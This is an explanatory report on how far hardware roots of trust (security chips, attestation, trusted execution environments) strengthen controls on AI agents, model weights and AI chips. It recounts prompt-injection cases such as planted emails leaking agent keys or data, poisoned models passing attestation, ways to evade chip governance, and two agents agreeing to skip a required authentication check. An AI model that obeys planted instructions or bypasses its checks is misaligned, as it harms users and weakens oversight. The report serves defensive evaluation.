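# Software-only and hardware-anchored controls for AI systems: how to measure what a hardware root of trust adds

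## What a hardware root of trust does for an AI control

A control on an AI system is a mechanism that limits, checks or records what the system, its operator or an intruder can do. Some controls are entirely software, while others depend on hardware that the software above it cannot alter, such as a security chip or a protected processor mode. The signing keys of AI agents illustrate the difference. An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling software tools. Operators increasingly let agents sign code changes, documents and software releases. Each signature requires a private key, a secret number that represents its owner's identity.

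If the key is stored in a file on the agent's machine, any program running with the agent's permissions can read it. Anyone who copies the key can then sign in the owner's name from any computer until the owner notices and revokes it. If a security chip generates and keeps the key instead, the agent sends data to the chip and gets back a signature, and the key never enters the computer's memory. An intruder may still be able to request signatures during the break-in, but cannot copy the key.

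Better software reduces a key's exposure but does not eliminate it. In *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, Sambrook and Sovio (2026) compare successive software arrangements for storing the key. In the crudest, the key sits in a plain file or an environment variable, which any tool the agent calls can read. A software vault keeps the key behind an interface but places it in raw form in the server's memory when it is used, so anyone who can copy that memory can get the key. Newer set-ups inject the key into an isolated container and never write it to disk, but a sufficiently privileged program can still read it while the container runs. In early 2026, OpenClaw, a widely used agent framework, leaked private keys in under five minutes because of instructions planted in an email.

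Moving the key into a chip prevents this kind of theft, but the chip still cannot distinguish a request the operator wanted from one an attacker planted in a document the agent read. Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem, in which someone without authority induces a component with legitimate authority to use it.

### Who can change the enforcement

Software-only controls run on hardware too. A content filter runs on a processor, and the barrier between two programs relies on privilege levels that the processor enforces. *SoK* (Schneider, Masti and colleagues, 2022) describes at least four such levels on most processors. Applications are at the top, followed by the operating system, the hypervisor (which divides one physical machine into several virtual ones) and the firmware. Code at a lower level can ordinarily read and rewrite what runs above it.

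The two kinds of control differ in who can change the enforcement without being stopped or noticed. For a software-only control, anyone who controls the machine's software can do so, whether that is the administrator, the cloud provider, or an intruder with the same powers. A hardware-anchored control relies on a component that those people cannot rewrite, either for its enforcement or for its evidence.

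*When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) describes the cloud version of the problem. A provider with access to the hypervisor can read a model's weights and a user's conversation in plaintext, whatever protections the application adds. This argument is about capability and does not establish how often providers, or people who have broken into them, do this. It also does not apply to attacks through a poisoned document that the agent reads during normal work, because those attacks need no privileged access.

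Engineers call everything that must work correctly for a control to hold its trusted computing base. For the key in a file, this includes the processor, the firmware, the hypervisor, the operating system, the honesty of the administrator and every program that can read the file. For the key in the chip, it shrinks to the chip, its firmware and the factory that made it, provided the claim is only that nobody can copy the key. If the claim is that the key signs nothing the operator did not want, the base also includes the software that composes the requests. The size of a trusted computing base therefore depends on the claim, and a base may look small only because the claim is modest.

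A hardware root of trust is a small hardware component at the base of a system, along with its keys and the first code to run, that the rest of the system must trust and cannot modify. "Trust" here means only that the rest of the system depends on it. If the root is faulty or its maker is dishonest, nothing that depends on it can reliably detect the problem.

### Keys, measurements and attestation

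The signing example uses one of a root of trust's three basic services, protected key storage. The device generates a pair of keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Software on the host receives a handle, a number that refers to the private key but contains none of it, and uses the handle to request operations such as signing or decrypting. Many devices share a standard programming interface called PKCS#11, so ordinary tools can use a key in a chip much as they would use one in a file. An owner can also import an existing key, but Sambrook and Sovio reserve the strongest guarantee for keys that the device generated. A copy of an imported key may survive wherever it was stored before.

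Measured boot produces a record of the code that a machine has loaded. Its unit is the measurement, a cryptographic hash of a piece of code: a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the code changes. When the machine starts, the first code to run comes from hardware or from memory that nobody can rewrite. Schneider and colleagues call this starting point the root of trust for measurement. It measures the next component and then hands over control, that component measures the one after it, and so on up the chain. In a common arrangement a security chip accumulates the results in a register that software can extend but cannot set to a value of its choice:

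new value = Hash(old value, new measurement)

A malicious component that loads late cannot erase the evidence that it loaded, because the component before it has already recorded its measurement and each new value depends on all the earlier ones.

In verified boot, also known as secure boot, each component checks the next against a signature or a reference value and halts the start-up if the check fails. Measured boot alone lets modified code run but makes the modification visible. Real systems usually combine the two. Some Intel and AMD machines can also begin a new chain of measurements long after power-on, using a special instruction that suspends everything else and then measures and launches a small signed module. This keeps the large body of start-up code out of the trusted computing base. In every variant, the measurement describes the code at the time of loading, so it doesn't change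 if an attacker later exploits a bug in properly loaded software.

Remote attestation is a signed statement from hardware telling a distant party which code a machine has loaded. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) use it to show users of an online agent that the agent's guardrail, a safety filter on its inputs and outputs, ran.

1. The hardware platform loads the filter program into an isolated area and computes its hash, m.
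2. For an input x and a response r, the program computes d = Hash(x, r). The platform puts m and d into one document and signs it with a key that the agent's developer cannot reach.
3. The user checks the signature by following a chain of certificates from the signing key up to the maker of the platform, for instance Intel or Amazon Web Services.
4. The user compares m with the value expected for the published filter program, and d with the hash of the input and response at hand.

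Each check detects a different kind of tampering. When Jin and colleagues changed a line of the filter's code, m failed to match in all 10 trials. Changing one random byte of the document invalidated the signature in all 100 trials, and changing the response produced a mismatch with d in all 100. These trials confirm that the implementation's cryptographic checks work as designed, but none of them tested an attack on the hardware.

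The last step requires someone to supply the expected value. Users can compute it themselves only if the program is public and they can rebuild it exactly. For its graphics processors, NVIDIA runs both a service that provides reference values and one that verifies reports. It also anchors the certificates for the signing keys in its own certificate authority. A customer who checks a report this way relies on NVIDIA for both the signature and the value to compare with the report.

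### The devices

A trusted platform module (TPM) is a small security component found in most modern PCs and many servers. It holds keys, stores boot measurements and signs statements about those measurements, following standards from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body. A hardware security module (HSM) is a dedicated device, often a plug-in card or a network appliance, that holds keys and uses them on request without releasing them. Both offer a limited set of operations, and neither is practical for running a language model.

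A trusted execution environment (TEE) runs whole programs in an area of a processor that hardware isolates from the operating system and the machine's administrator. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains that many TEEs encrypt data before it goes to memory and decrypt it only for computation. The industry sells this as confidential computing. Schneider and colleagues found no single accepted definition of a TEE, though most designs offer some mix of verifiable launch, isolation while running, protected links to other devices and secure storage.

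The size of the isolated area affects how much software has to be trusted. Intel's SGX protects selected parts of an application. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect an entire virtual machine. Customers can then move existing software in with little change, but the trusted computing base includes a whole operating system. Arm's TrustZone, common in phones, divides the processor into a normal and a secure world.

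TEEs also differ in which attackers they are designed to stop. Schneider and colleagues sort attackers by what they control. Some control only an ordinary program on the same machine, some control the operating system or the start-up code, and some can tap the wiring between chips or open the chip itself. As of 2022, Schneider and colleagues knew of no TEE design that defended against an attacker who opens the chip or manipulates its clock and voltage. This is a reason to discount a vendor's claim, repeated in RAND's guide, that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access".

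Large AI models run on graphics processors (GPUs), and a TEE in the main processor does not by itself protect a GPU's memory. NVIDIA's H100 extends the protection to GPU memory. According to an article in ACM Queue, the H100 has a root of trust on the chip, starts through secure and measured boot, opens a secure session with its driver, which runs inside a TEE on the main processor, and generates a signed report of its measurements. The two processors encrypt the data they exchange. Intel's verification service supports the H100 and the newer B200, but Intel still calls the use of a GPU as a TEE "a relatively new concept".

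### Which AI controls use these services

Developers, chip makers and governments have taken up hardware anchoring for at least six purposes, and some of these uses are far more mature than others.

Protection of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, is the furthest along. A developer sends encrypted weights to a machine that someone else owns. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes an arrangement in which the machine produces an attestation report, and a key broker service releases the decryption key into protected memory only if the report passes. The necessary processors are on sale. According to NVIDIA, the arrangement does not cover bugs in the application, an operator who shuts the workload down, or network traffic outside the protected area. Forough and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of more than 600 IT leaders in which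 18% of organisations had confidential computing in production and another 57% were piloting or testing it. These figures cover all uses of the technology, not just protecting weights. Forough and colleagues also found no established framework that covers the whole of an agent, whose memory, tools and messages may each sit outside the protected area.

Chip location reporting is also in use, though hardware anchors only part of it. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring program that customers install on their servers, collects measurements from the GPU, signed with certificates on the device, and sends them to NVIDIA for verification. The signature helps establish which GPU the measurements came from. The GPU's location is estimated from its operating data and network delays, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet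 Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the cryptographic part works on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not on older Hopper chips such as the H100. On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would make the program compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI processors) outside the United States. By NVIDIA's count, the program already covered more than 100,000 GPUs, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

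Stricter location checks are still proposals. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a Georgetown University research centre, favours a system of pings, in which servers at known locations time a chip's replies. Because no signal travels faster than light, the reply time sets a maximum distance between chip and server. CSET judged the cost feasible but "non-trivial" and the shortcomings significant. The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported AI chips. In early December 2026, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders had agreed to put the Act into the annual defence bill, but it was not yet law. The Act would not necessarily require a root of trust, since the March committee text that Rehman (2026) quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* allows a mechanism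 in software, firmware or hardware, or a physical one such as periodic audits.

Businesses have long bought HSMs for signing code, but using them to hold AI agents' keys is new. Sambrook and Sovio built a research prototype that lets a language model call an HSM, with a set of checks on what it may sign.

Proving that a safety filter ran is also at the prototype stage, although Jin and colleagues connected their system to a working Telegram bot. It uses Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, so the user has to trust Amazon to measure the code correctly. Jin and colleagues warn developers against advertising the result as proof of safety. Their warning is justified because the content filter in their experiments caught 54% of the unsafe examples, and attestation does not raise that share.

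Chip licensing and off-switches are still proposals. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that would operate only with a valid cryptographic licence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) summarises a design that would scatter 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, each able to cut off essential logic. The blocks would have fewer than 40,000 transistors each and together take up less than 1% of an H100. The obstacle is engineering, and Ansari counts enforcement built into hardware among the least mature of the 20 mechanisms he reviews. He cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then four more years before enough chips include the mechanism. Jacobs reports in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that NVIDIA's monitoring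 software cannot disable a GPU.

Proposals to limit chip performance for governance are at the same early stage. They include halting a chip after a set number of operations and capping how many chips can connect to one another. The H100 already counts its operations, but Ansari considers those counters the weakest starting point against an adversary because they were designed for debugging and can be accessed through firmware interfaces.

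## Defining the quantity to be measured

How much security a hardware root of trust adds depends on the asset, the attacker, the attacker's access, and the outcome that counts as a failure, so all four have to be specified before it can be measured. The attacker may be as limited as a stranger who sends an email or as capable as a government with its own semiconductor laboratory. Changing any of the four can change how much security the same chip adds from a great deal to none.

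### What a claim has to name

How much a hardware root of trust adds depends on which outcome is measured. Keeping an AI agent's signing key in a chip can prevent nearly all copying of the key, but almost none of the signatures that the operator did not want. In *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing*, Sambrook (2026) places the main risk in those unwanted signatures, where what the agent tries to do differs from what the user intended.

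The attacker's access matters as much as the outcome. A remote user can only send inputs through the normal channels, an administrator controls the machine's software, and a physical holder has physical access to the running machine. Confidential computing mainly protects against the administrator. *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer* (2025) describes the standard attacker as one who controls all the system software but does not attack the hardware or exploit a bug in the protected program. Customers must therefore trust whoever physically hosts the machine, according to *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025).

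That host is often the company the customer wanted protection from. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) explain in *AMD SEV-SNP* that in current clouds the same firm usually runs the hypervisor and owns the building. AMD's design treats the firm as hostile when it runs the hypervisor, but relies on it, as owner of the building, not to tap the memory bus or disturb the voltage. So "does this protect us from the cloud provider?" is still too vague. An administrator with full control of the hypervisor should not be able to read the customer's memory, while a technician with the right equipment at the running server might. Either of them can switch the machine off, and SEV-SNP does not guarantee availability, so the hardware adds nothing if the outcome being measured is "the provider stops our service".

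### Which attacker

The owner of an AI chip may attack the controls on it, a threat that cloud security rarely considers. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, uses "adversary" for anyone who tries to get around a mechanism on the chip, including an ordinary company evading a regulation. Ansari divides such adversaries into three classes.

Commercial actors want to avoid licence costs or reporting duties. They mostly attack the logic of a control by modifying poorly protected firmware, reshaping a workload so that a monitor does not recognise it as AI training, or exploiting a mistake in the code that checks licences. Ansari thinks signed firmware and a properly enforced secure boot can, in principle, deal with these attacks.

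Well-resourced non-state groups in permissive jurisdictions can also carry out some physical attacks. They can buy equipment on the open market that helps them infer a key from a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions, or disturb the voltage as the chip checks a licence. Ansari doubts that the tiny security blocks proposed for chip off-switches have enough room for defences against these attacks.

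States have laboratories that can open a chip, probe its wiring and edit its circuits with an ion beam. They work on one chip at a time, and Ansari considers doing this to thousands of chips economically implausible. He worries more about a backdoor planted during design, packaging or manufacture, which would reach every chip in a production run. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) found that no single countermeasure is sufficient against attacks on chip production.

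These classes describe motives and typical methods. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) uses a finer scale of attackers' resources, with five levels taken from earlier RAND work. The lowest is roughly one person with some security expertise, several days and up to $1,000. The middle level is ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million, and it also includes insiders, who have less money but much better access. The highest is 1,000 specialists with years and up to $1 billion. A claim that names one of these levels is much easier to test than one about "sophisticated attackers".

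An attacker's attitude to being caught also matters. CNAS distinguishes three settings, whose definitions O'Gara and colleagues quote. In minimally adversarial settings, attackers spend little and are very averse to discovery. In covertly adversarial settings, they spend substantially but still want to stay hidden. In openly adversarial settings, they spend heavily and do not care whether they are discovered.

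O'Gara and colleagues call a measure tamper-proof if no relevant attacker has the means to defeat it, and tamper-resistant if defeating it is too expensive for some attackers but not all. A tamper-evident measure lets an inspector notice an attack quickly and cheaply but does not stop it, and a tamper-respondent measure reacts to the attack, for instance by deleting keys. Ansari argues that governance does not require tamper-proof chips. In his view, cheating only has to cost commercial and non-state actors more than complying, while for states it is enough that tampering leaves evidence someone can later find. He compares this to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors verify what states declare about their nuclear material.

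The argument is persuasive for a state that wants to stay in an agreement and keep its reputation. It depends on inspectors reaching the chips, a condition CNAS also states explicitly when it says tamper evidence could suffice where occasional physical inspection is possible. Inspectors can't examine a smuggled chip in an unknown building. Evidence of tampering also doesn't restrain an openly adversarial state, though the other parties can learn from it what has happened.

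The standard also changes what to count. Suppose a state opens a sealed chip and defeats its licence check, and an inspector finds the broken seal a month later. The hardware failed if the outcome is defined as "the chip ran without a licence", but it worked if the outcome is "the chip ran without a licence and nobody found out within 90 days". An evaluator has to choose between these definitions before seeing the results.

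### The formula

Once the claim is specific, the quantity to measure is the added protection, which is the reduction in successful attacks when hardware anchoring replaces a software-only arrangement (the software baseline) and all else stays the same. Four numbers determine this reduction.

added protection = A(1 − h)(1 − d) − n

- A is the rate at which attacks succeed by the covered path, the route that the hardware is meant to close, under the software baseline.
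- h is the share of those attempts in which the attacker breaks the hardware.
- d is the share of blocked attempts that succeed by another route.
- n is the rate of new failures that the hardware causes.

The formula is the total rate of successful attacks under the baseline minus the total rate with the hardware in place. Let B be the baseline rate of success by all other routes, so that the baseline total is A + B. With the hardware in place, attackers who break it still succeed at a rate of Ah. The hardware blocks the remaining A(1 − h), but a share d of those attackers get in some other way, which adds A(1 − h)d. The new total also includes n and the unchanged B, which cancels in the subtraction.

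Here is an example with invented numbers. Of 1,000 attempts against the software baseline, 150 succeed by the covered path and 50 by other paths. Nobody breaks the hardware (h = 0), a third of the blocked attackers succeed by another path (d = 1/3), and the hardware causes no new failures (n = 0).

| Successes per 1,000 attempts (invented) | Software baseline | With hardware |
|---|---|---|
| By the covered path | 150 | 0 |
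| By other routes from the start | 50 | 50 |
| By other routes after being blocked | 0 | 50 |
| Total | 200 | 100 |

The added protection is 0.15 × 1 × 2/3 = 0.10, or 100 fewer successful break-ins per 1,000 attempts. A vendor could truthfully report the same result as "blocks 100% of key theft", because the control stops every attempt on the path it covers. A customer counting all break-ins would call it a 50% reduction.

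If attackers broke the hardware in a fifth of cases, the gain would drop from 100 to 80. If the hardware also caused 10 new failures per 1,000 attempts, the gain would be 70. The gain can never exceed A, so a stronger software baseline leaves less for the hardware to add. The gain can also be negative. For hardware that has been proposed but not built, h has no measured value, and an analyst can only ask how large h could be before the gain disappears.

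The term n is easy to misuse because "new failures" could cover many kinds of failure. O'Gara and colleagues note that tamper-responsive enclosures could raise false alerts and interrupt training, and that a rate that is negligible for one chip may be a nuisance across thousands. For example, if each chip raised one false alert every ten years (an invented figure), a cluster of 10,000 chips would have nearly three a day. Those alerts belong in n if the outcome being measured is lost service, but if it is stolen weights, they are a separate drawback, and subtracting them from prevented thefts would mix two units.

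A forged attestation can cause a new failure, the theft of model weights. Asad and colleagues report that researchers extracted the secret seed behind attestation on first-generation SEV-SNP processors, which made it possible to forge reports. A developer who would have kept the weights in-house without the hardware could send them to a machine only because its report looks genuine, and lose them.

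### Displacement

Attackers whom the hardware blocks on the covered path may succeed by another route, and d measures this displacement. If d is close to 1, the hardware can add very little even if it works perfectly on the covered path.

Ansari's survey of chip governance describes several possible ways around controls that don't require attacking a chip. A customer whom one cloud provider turns away can move to a provider in a less regulated country. A developer can split a training run among providers so that each part stays below a reporting threshold. Ansari cites a RAND calculation that someone could in theory have disguised the training of BLOOM, an open language model, as 58 separate runs. A developer can also train a large model, never release it, and use its outputs to train a smaller one below the threshold. These examples show that displacement is feasible, but not how often blocked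 attackers would attempt it.

The value of d depends heavily on the asset. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal algorithmic insights, meaning the techniques and know-how behind AI systems, and stress that distinct routes can each lead to compromise on their own. Only one of the 44 involves penetrating hardware security. Others include bribery, former employees, misconfigured systems and someone reading a screen over a researcher's shoulder. The experts they consulted rated exploiting weaknesses in personnel and process as highly feasible for attackers at every level of resources. For insights, d is probably high, because they can leak in a conversation. A thief has fewer alternatives when the target is a private key whose only copy is inside a chip.

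The value of d depends on the controls around the hardware, so it is not a property of the chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers for checking that states comply with an agreement. One layer is security features on AI chips. The others are taps on the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. In the invented example, if other controls cut d from 1/3 to 1/10, the same chip would prevent 135 successes instead of 100. We therefore cannot assume that one organisation's value of d applies to another.

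### What the formula holds fixed

The formula compares the same attempts, by the same mix of attackers, with and without the hardware. Real attackers may respond to the hardware by giving up, choosing another victim or buying better tools. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the weaker attackers give up, so attempts fall from 1,000 to 300 and successes from 200 to 90. The success rate rises from 20% to 30%, although fewer than half as many attacks succeed. An evaluator who expects deterrence therefore has to estimate the number of attempts separately.

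The mix of attackers matters even if none of them changes behaviour, because h and d are averages. If 140 of the 150 covered successes come from ordinary thieves who never break the hardware and 10 come from a state that always does, h is about 7%. That low figure is misleading if the state would do the most damage with the asset. Calculating separately for each class of attacker avoids this problem and allows different harms to be weighted differently.

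Two further assumptions are less obvious. The first is that the hardware doesn't affect the 50 successes by other routes. This could be false if, for example, the new device came with a rewrite of the surrounding software that closed some of those routes. The improvement from the rewrite would then be wrongly attributed to the hardware. The second assumption concerns failures that happen together. An h of 1% might mean that attackers defeat one chip in a hundred, or that there is a 1% chance of a factory backdoor that defeats all of them at once. The expected number of successes is the same in both cases, but most owners would not consider the risks equal.

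### Choosing a unit

Attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal, fits the formula directly. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examine when two such rates are comparable. They wrote about jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to comply with harmful requests, but the reasoning also applies here. A measured rate estimates an underlying probability, which only has meaning relative to a stated threat model that specifies what counts as success, which goals the attackers have, and under what conditions they work. Both rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing, and both must measure them accurately. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one, a mismatch that adding more patients would not fix.

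Security testers can make the same mistake by allowing more tries against one system than the other. An attack with a 10% chance of success per try has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries. If testers allow ten tries against the software baseline and only one against the hardware, the hardware will look much more secure even if it adds no protection.

Even two comparable rates describe only the attacks in the test set, and whoever built the set chose the proportion of each kind. Suppose the 1,000 invented attempts were 500 attempts to steal a key, 150 of them successful, and 500 attempts to misuse it, 50 of them successful. If theft makes up only 5% of attempts in the field, the same success rates give 15 successful thefts and 95 successful misuses per 1,000 attempts. The hardware then prevents 10 successes instead of 100. The proportions in the field are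 hard to obtain. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) criticises cost-benefit models of security for relying on the likelihood of an attack with and without a given tool, which analysts always estimate and often cannot validate.

Measuring the cost of a successful attack does not require estimating a frequency, so it suits expensive physical attacks that nobody will run a thousand times. *Discovering, quantifying, and displaying attacks* (2016) describes a formal method in which an analyst finds the sets of channels an attacker would have to compromise, combines the costs of the channels in each set, and ranks the attacks. The measure is misleading if it covers only the attack path that the hardware protects. If a chip raises the cost of copying a key from $1,000 to $1 million, but bribing an employee costs $5,000, displacement to bribery means that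 the cost of the cheapest attack rises only to $5,000.

The price of an attack also depends on the attacker. A laboratory that already owns an ion-beam machine would spend less than a gang that has to rent one, and O'Gara and colleagues note that such equipment is getting cheaper. *GAUGE* (2026), a framework for measuring cryptographic security, replaces the single number with a function that gives the attack effort under each of a family of cost models. For AI hardware, a simple version would give separate figures for the effort needed for the first success and for each later one. This would distinguish an attack that takes a year on the first chip and a minute on every later chip from one that takes a month every time.

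Time to detection is the natural measure for tamper-evident hardware and for any asset that the owner can revoke, such as a signing key. It is much less useful for model weights, because detecting a theft does not recover the copy. Average time to detection can also mislead, because it leaves out attacks that nobody detects. If an owner suffers ten intrusions, finds five after one day each and never finds the rest, the average is one day. If better hardware also exposes two of the hidden intrusions after 100 days each, the average rises to 29 days, even though detection has improved. The share of attacks found within a fixed period does not have this problem.

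Counting the parties who must be trusted requires no attack data, so it can be done even for a chip that nobody has made. But the count treats all parties as equal. Asad and colleagues describe SEV-SNP as exchanging trust in many parties for concentrated trust in one, AMD. The count falls, but a mistake by AMD now affects every customer at once. The count can also rise as protection improves. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) adds evidence from a TPM to an ordinary TEE so that a customer can check where a protected virtual machine is running. The customer must then trust the maker of the TPM as well as the maker of the processor, and still relies on the cloud provider to prevent physical tampering. A list of the parties and what each could do if dishonest is more useful than the count.

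## Sorting failures by whether hardware can change them

Hardware can only stop attacks that have to get past it, and many attacks on AI systems don't have to. In the EchoLeak exploit of 2025, which Forough and colleagues describe, a single malicious email could make Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, send out sensitive data without the user doing anything. Copilot already had access to the data and read the email as part of its normal work, so the attacker did not need to read protected memory, copy a key or alter start-up code. The same attack would work against an assistant running inside a TEE.

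An evaluator can identify such cases before testing anything:

1. List the ways the control can fail, and note what access the attacker needs for each. It helps to follow the data through the system, from the agent's inputs to its stored memory, the link between the main processor and the GPU, its calls to tools and its messages to other agents.
2. For each failure, ask whether the attacker must cross a boundary that hardware can enforce, such as the edge of a protected memory area or the interface of a chip that holds keys. If not, anchoring the control in hardware will not change the failure.
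3. If so, ask whether ordinary software could hold the same boundary against the same attacker. It usually can if the attacker does not control the machine's software.
4. List what else has to work once the hardware is in place, because each of those things can fail too.

Sorting failures by attacker alone is too coarse. Forough and colleagues fairly conclude that confidential computing mainly addresses a malicious infrastructure operator, but the same operator can also refuse to run the machine, which a TEE can't prevent. Each failure falls into one of four groups, depending on the answers to the questions.

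| Group | What puts a failure here | AI examples |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware needed or hard to replace | The attack crosses a boundary, and the attacker controls the software that would otherwise guard it | A hostile administrator reads model weights from memory. An intruder copies a device's identity. Someone restores an old version of an agent with a known flaw. Altered boot code hides itself. The holder of a disconnected machine removes a usage limit. An operator has to prove something to a distant party who does not trust them. |
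| Either will do | The attack crosses a boundary, but the attacker does not control the software guarding it | One customer's job reads data that another left on a shared GPU. A thief reuses an access token found in a log. An agent decides to skip a security check. |
| Neither helps | The attack crosses no boundary that hardware could enforce | A planted document induces an agent to misuse its legitimate authority. The operator's policy allows too much. A safety filter misjudges a message. Someone poisoned the model before the machine measured it. |
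| Hardware introduces the failure | The failure exists only because the hardware is there | The maker's signing keys leak. Nobody can patch a flaw in the chip's permanent code. A broken chip locks the owner out. |

### When the attacker controls the software

Encryption protects a model's weights on disk and in transit, but a processor normally needs them in plaintext to compute, and an administrator who controls the hypervisor can read them then. Cryptographic methods can prevent this without special hardware, either by computing on encrypted data or by splitting a computation among several parties so that none of them learns the inputs. Forough and colleagues put the slowdown at a factor of 100 to 10,000, so a reply that takes one second would take between 100 seconds and nearly three hours. Hardware is therefore hard to replace here, though this could change if the cryptography gets much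 faster.

An identity that is only data is easy to copy. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that anyone can duplicate a container image, a model checkpoint or an API key, and that nothing cryptographic distinguishes the copies. An attacker could run hundreds of copies of one agent under a single credential to sway a vote or a reputation system. A key that cannot leave its chip prevents the simplest version of this attack. Attestation is weaker because it identifies the program, and the same program produces the same measurement on a second genuine machine. *AI Identity* therefore says that TEE attestation makes cloning harder but does not prevent it. A verifier who needs to know that only one instance exists has to tie the credential to a key unique to one device.

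In a rollback attack, someone who controls the disk replaces an agent's current state with an older copy. This could bring back a flaw the developer has since fixed or a permission the owner has withdrawn. Every file in the old copy still decrypts correctly and carries a valid signature. According to Forough and colleagues, TEEs do not prevent this by themselves and need an additional mechanism to track state. This could be a hardware counter that only goes up, or a remote server that stores the latest version number. If the machine can reach the server and the attacker does not control it, the server works just as well as the counter, and the failure moves from the first group to the second.

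A network connection matters even more for usage limits. A developer that serves a model from its own data centre can cut off a customer with ordinary software. If the developer ships the model inside a robot, the customer can disconnect the robot and edit any limit that exists only in software. Only a component that the customer cannot rewrite can keep enforcing the limit. That component also has to withstand an owner who can work on the device undisturbed, which is harder than keeping out a cloud administrator.

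Altered boot code belongs in this group because it runs before the software that might look for it. A virus scanner reads files through the layers below it, and malicious code in those layers can give it clean copies.

Proving to a distant party what a machine is running is difficult for a similar reason. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, note that an agent can present a valid software credential while running a compromised model on a tampered-with machine. The credential establishes only who the agent claims to be, so the distant party also needs something the machine's operator cannot control to report what the machine is running.

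### When ordinary software is enough

Data can leak between customers who share a GPU. Forough and colleagues report that a vulnerability called LeftoverLocals allowed one customer to reconstruct another's conversation with a language model from data left in GPU memory. Hardware isolation can help prevent this, but so can a driver that clears the memory between jobs, because the attacker is another customer who cannot change the driver.

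Stolen access tokens show why each entry on the list has to state what the attacker can reach. An agent presents a token to a service to show that it has permission, and a thief who finds the token in a log file can ordinarily use it from anywhere. Otsuka and colleagues describe a standard called DPoP, which ties the token to a pair of keys and requires a new signature with every request, so the token is useless without the private key. That key can be stored in an ordinary file if the thief has only the log, but it has to be in hardware if the thief can also read the agent's files or memory.

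Some failures depend on whether a check runs in the language model or in the program around it. Kurtz and Krawiecka describe an experiment in which two AI agents had a policy of authenticating each other before working together. In one run, they agreed to skip the check in one direction, which the experimenters attributed to the models treating the policy as negotiable. Kurtz and Krawiecka conclude, surely correctly, that such checks belong in deterministic components outside the model. An ordinary program that refuses to open the connection unless both checks succeed would be enough, and running it in a TEE would add nothing unless somebody might tamper with the machine.

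### When nobody has to cross a boundary

Otsuka and colleagues describe an agent hijacked mid-session by text planted in its inputs. The agent's token still has a correct signature, its model's hash still matches, and every other cryptographic check passes, although the agent now follows an attacker's instructions. A TEE still runs the hijacked agent, and may keep its memory secret from the cloud provider while the agent itself sends the contents to the attacker. Similarly, Sambrook and Sovio found that a hardware keystore prevents theft of a signing key but not the confused deputy problem, in which an attacker tricks a program with legitimate access into misusing the key.

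Attestation also does not help when someone poisoned the model before the machine loaded it. Forough and colleagues note that such a model passes attestation and then runs as the attacker intended. Nor does attestation stop a tool that proves its identity from returning harmful instructions.

"Neither helps" refers only to the choice between enforcing a control in software and enforcing it in hardware. Better software can often reduce these failures. A developer can train the model to resist planted instructions, narrow an overly broad policy, or require a person to approve risky actions. An evaluator should make those improvements in both arrangements before comparing them.

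### Failures that arrive with the hardware

Some of these failures follow from the properties that make the hardware useful. If attackers cannot rewrite the first code a chip runs, its maker cannot correct a mistake in that code after the chip leaves the factory. If nobody can copy a key out of a chip, the key is lost when the chip breaks, unless the owner has kept a second copy elsewhere, which a thief might find.

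Dependence on the hardware maker is less visible to the customer. Forged attestations became possible on first-generation SEV-SNP processors, and this failure belongs in this group because a software-only control has no attestation key to steal.

Lockouts can also happen when nothing has broken. Suppose an operator installs a legitimate update on a server that must pass attestation before it receives a model's decryption key. The update changes the server's measurement, and if nobody has added the new value to the approved list, the server fails attestation and cannot load the model. Forough and colleagues mention two other sources of fragility: dependence on attestation services and limits on protected memory.

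Software-only controls can also cause lockouts, for example when someone forgets a password or a certificate expires. The term for new failures in the formula for added protection, n, therefore includes only the failures that the hardware adds.

### Proof that a safety filter ran

Bots on services such as Telegram are often AI agents run by strangers. A bot's developer may advertise that a well-known safety filter checks its replies, but the user has no way to confirm this. Jin and colleagues built Proof-of-Guardrail for this situation. The attacker in their threat model is the developer, who skips the filter or runs a modified version while claiming to run the real one. The threat model also covers developers who carelessly misconfigure the filter.

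Ordinary software cannot prove that the genuine filter is running on the developer's own machine. The developer controls any program that would report on the filter, and could use that program's signing key to sign a statement naming the genuine filter while running something else. An outside auditor could watch the machine, but Jin and colleagues object that agents operate across many platforms with no auditor whom everyone trusts, and that developers regard their agents' instructions as trade secrets.

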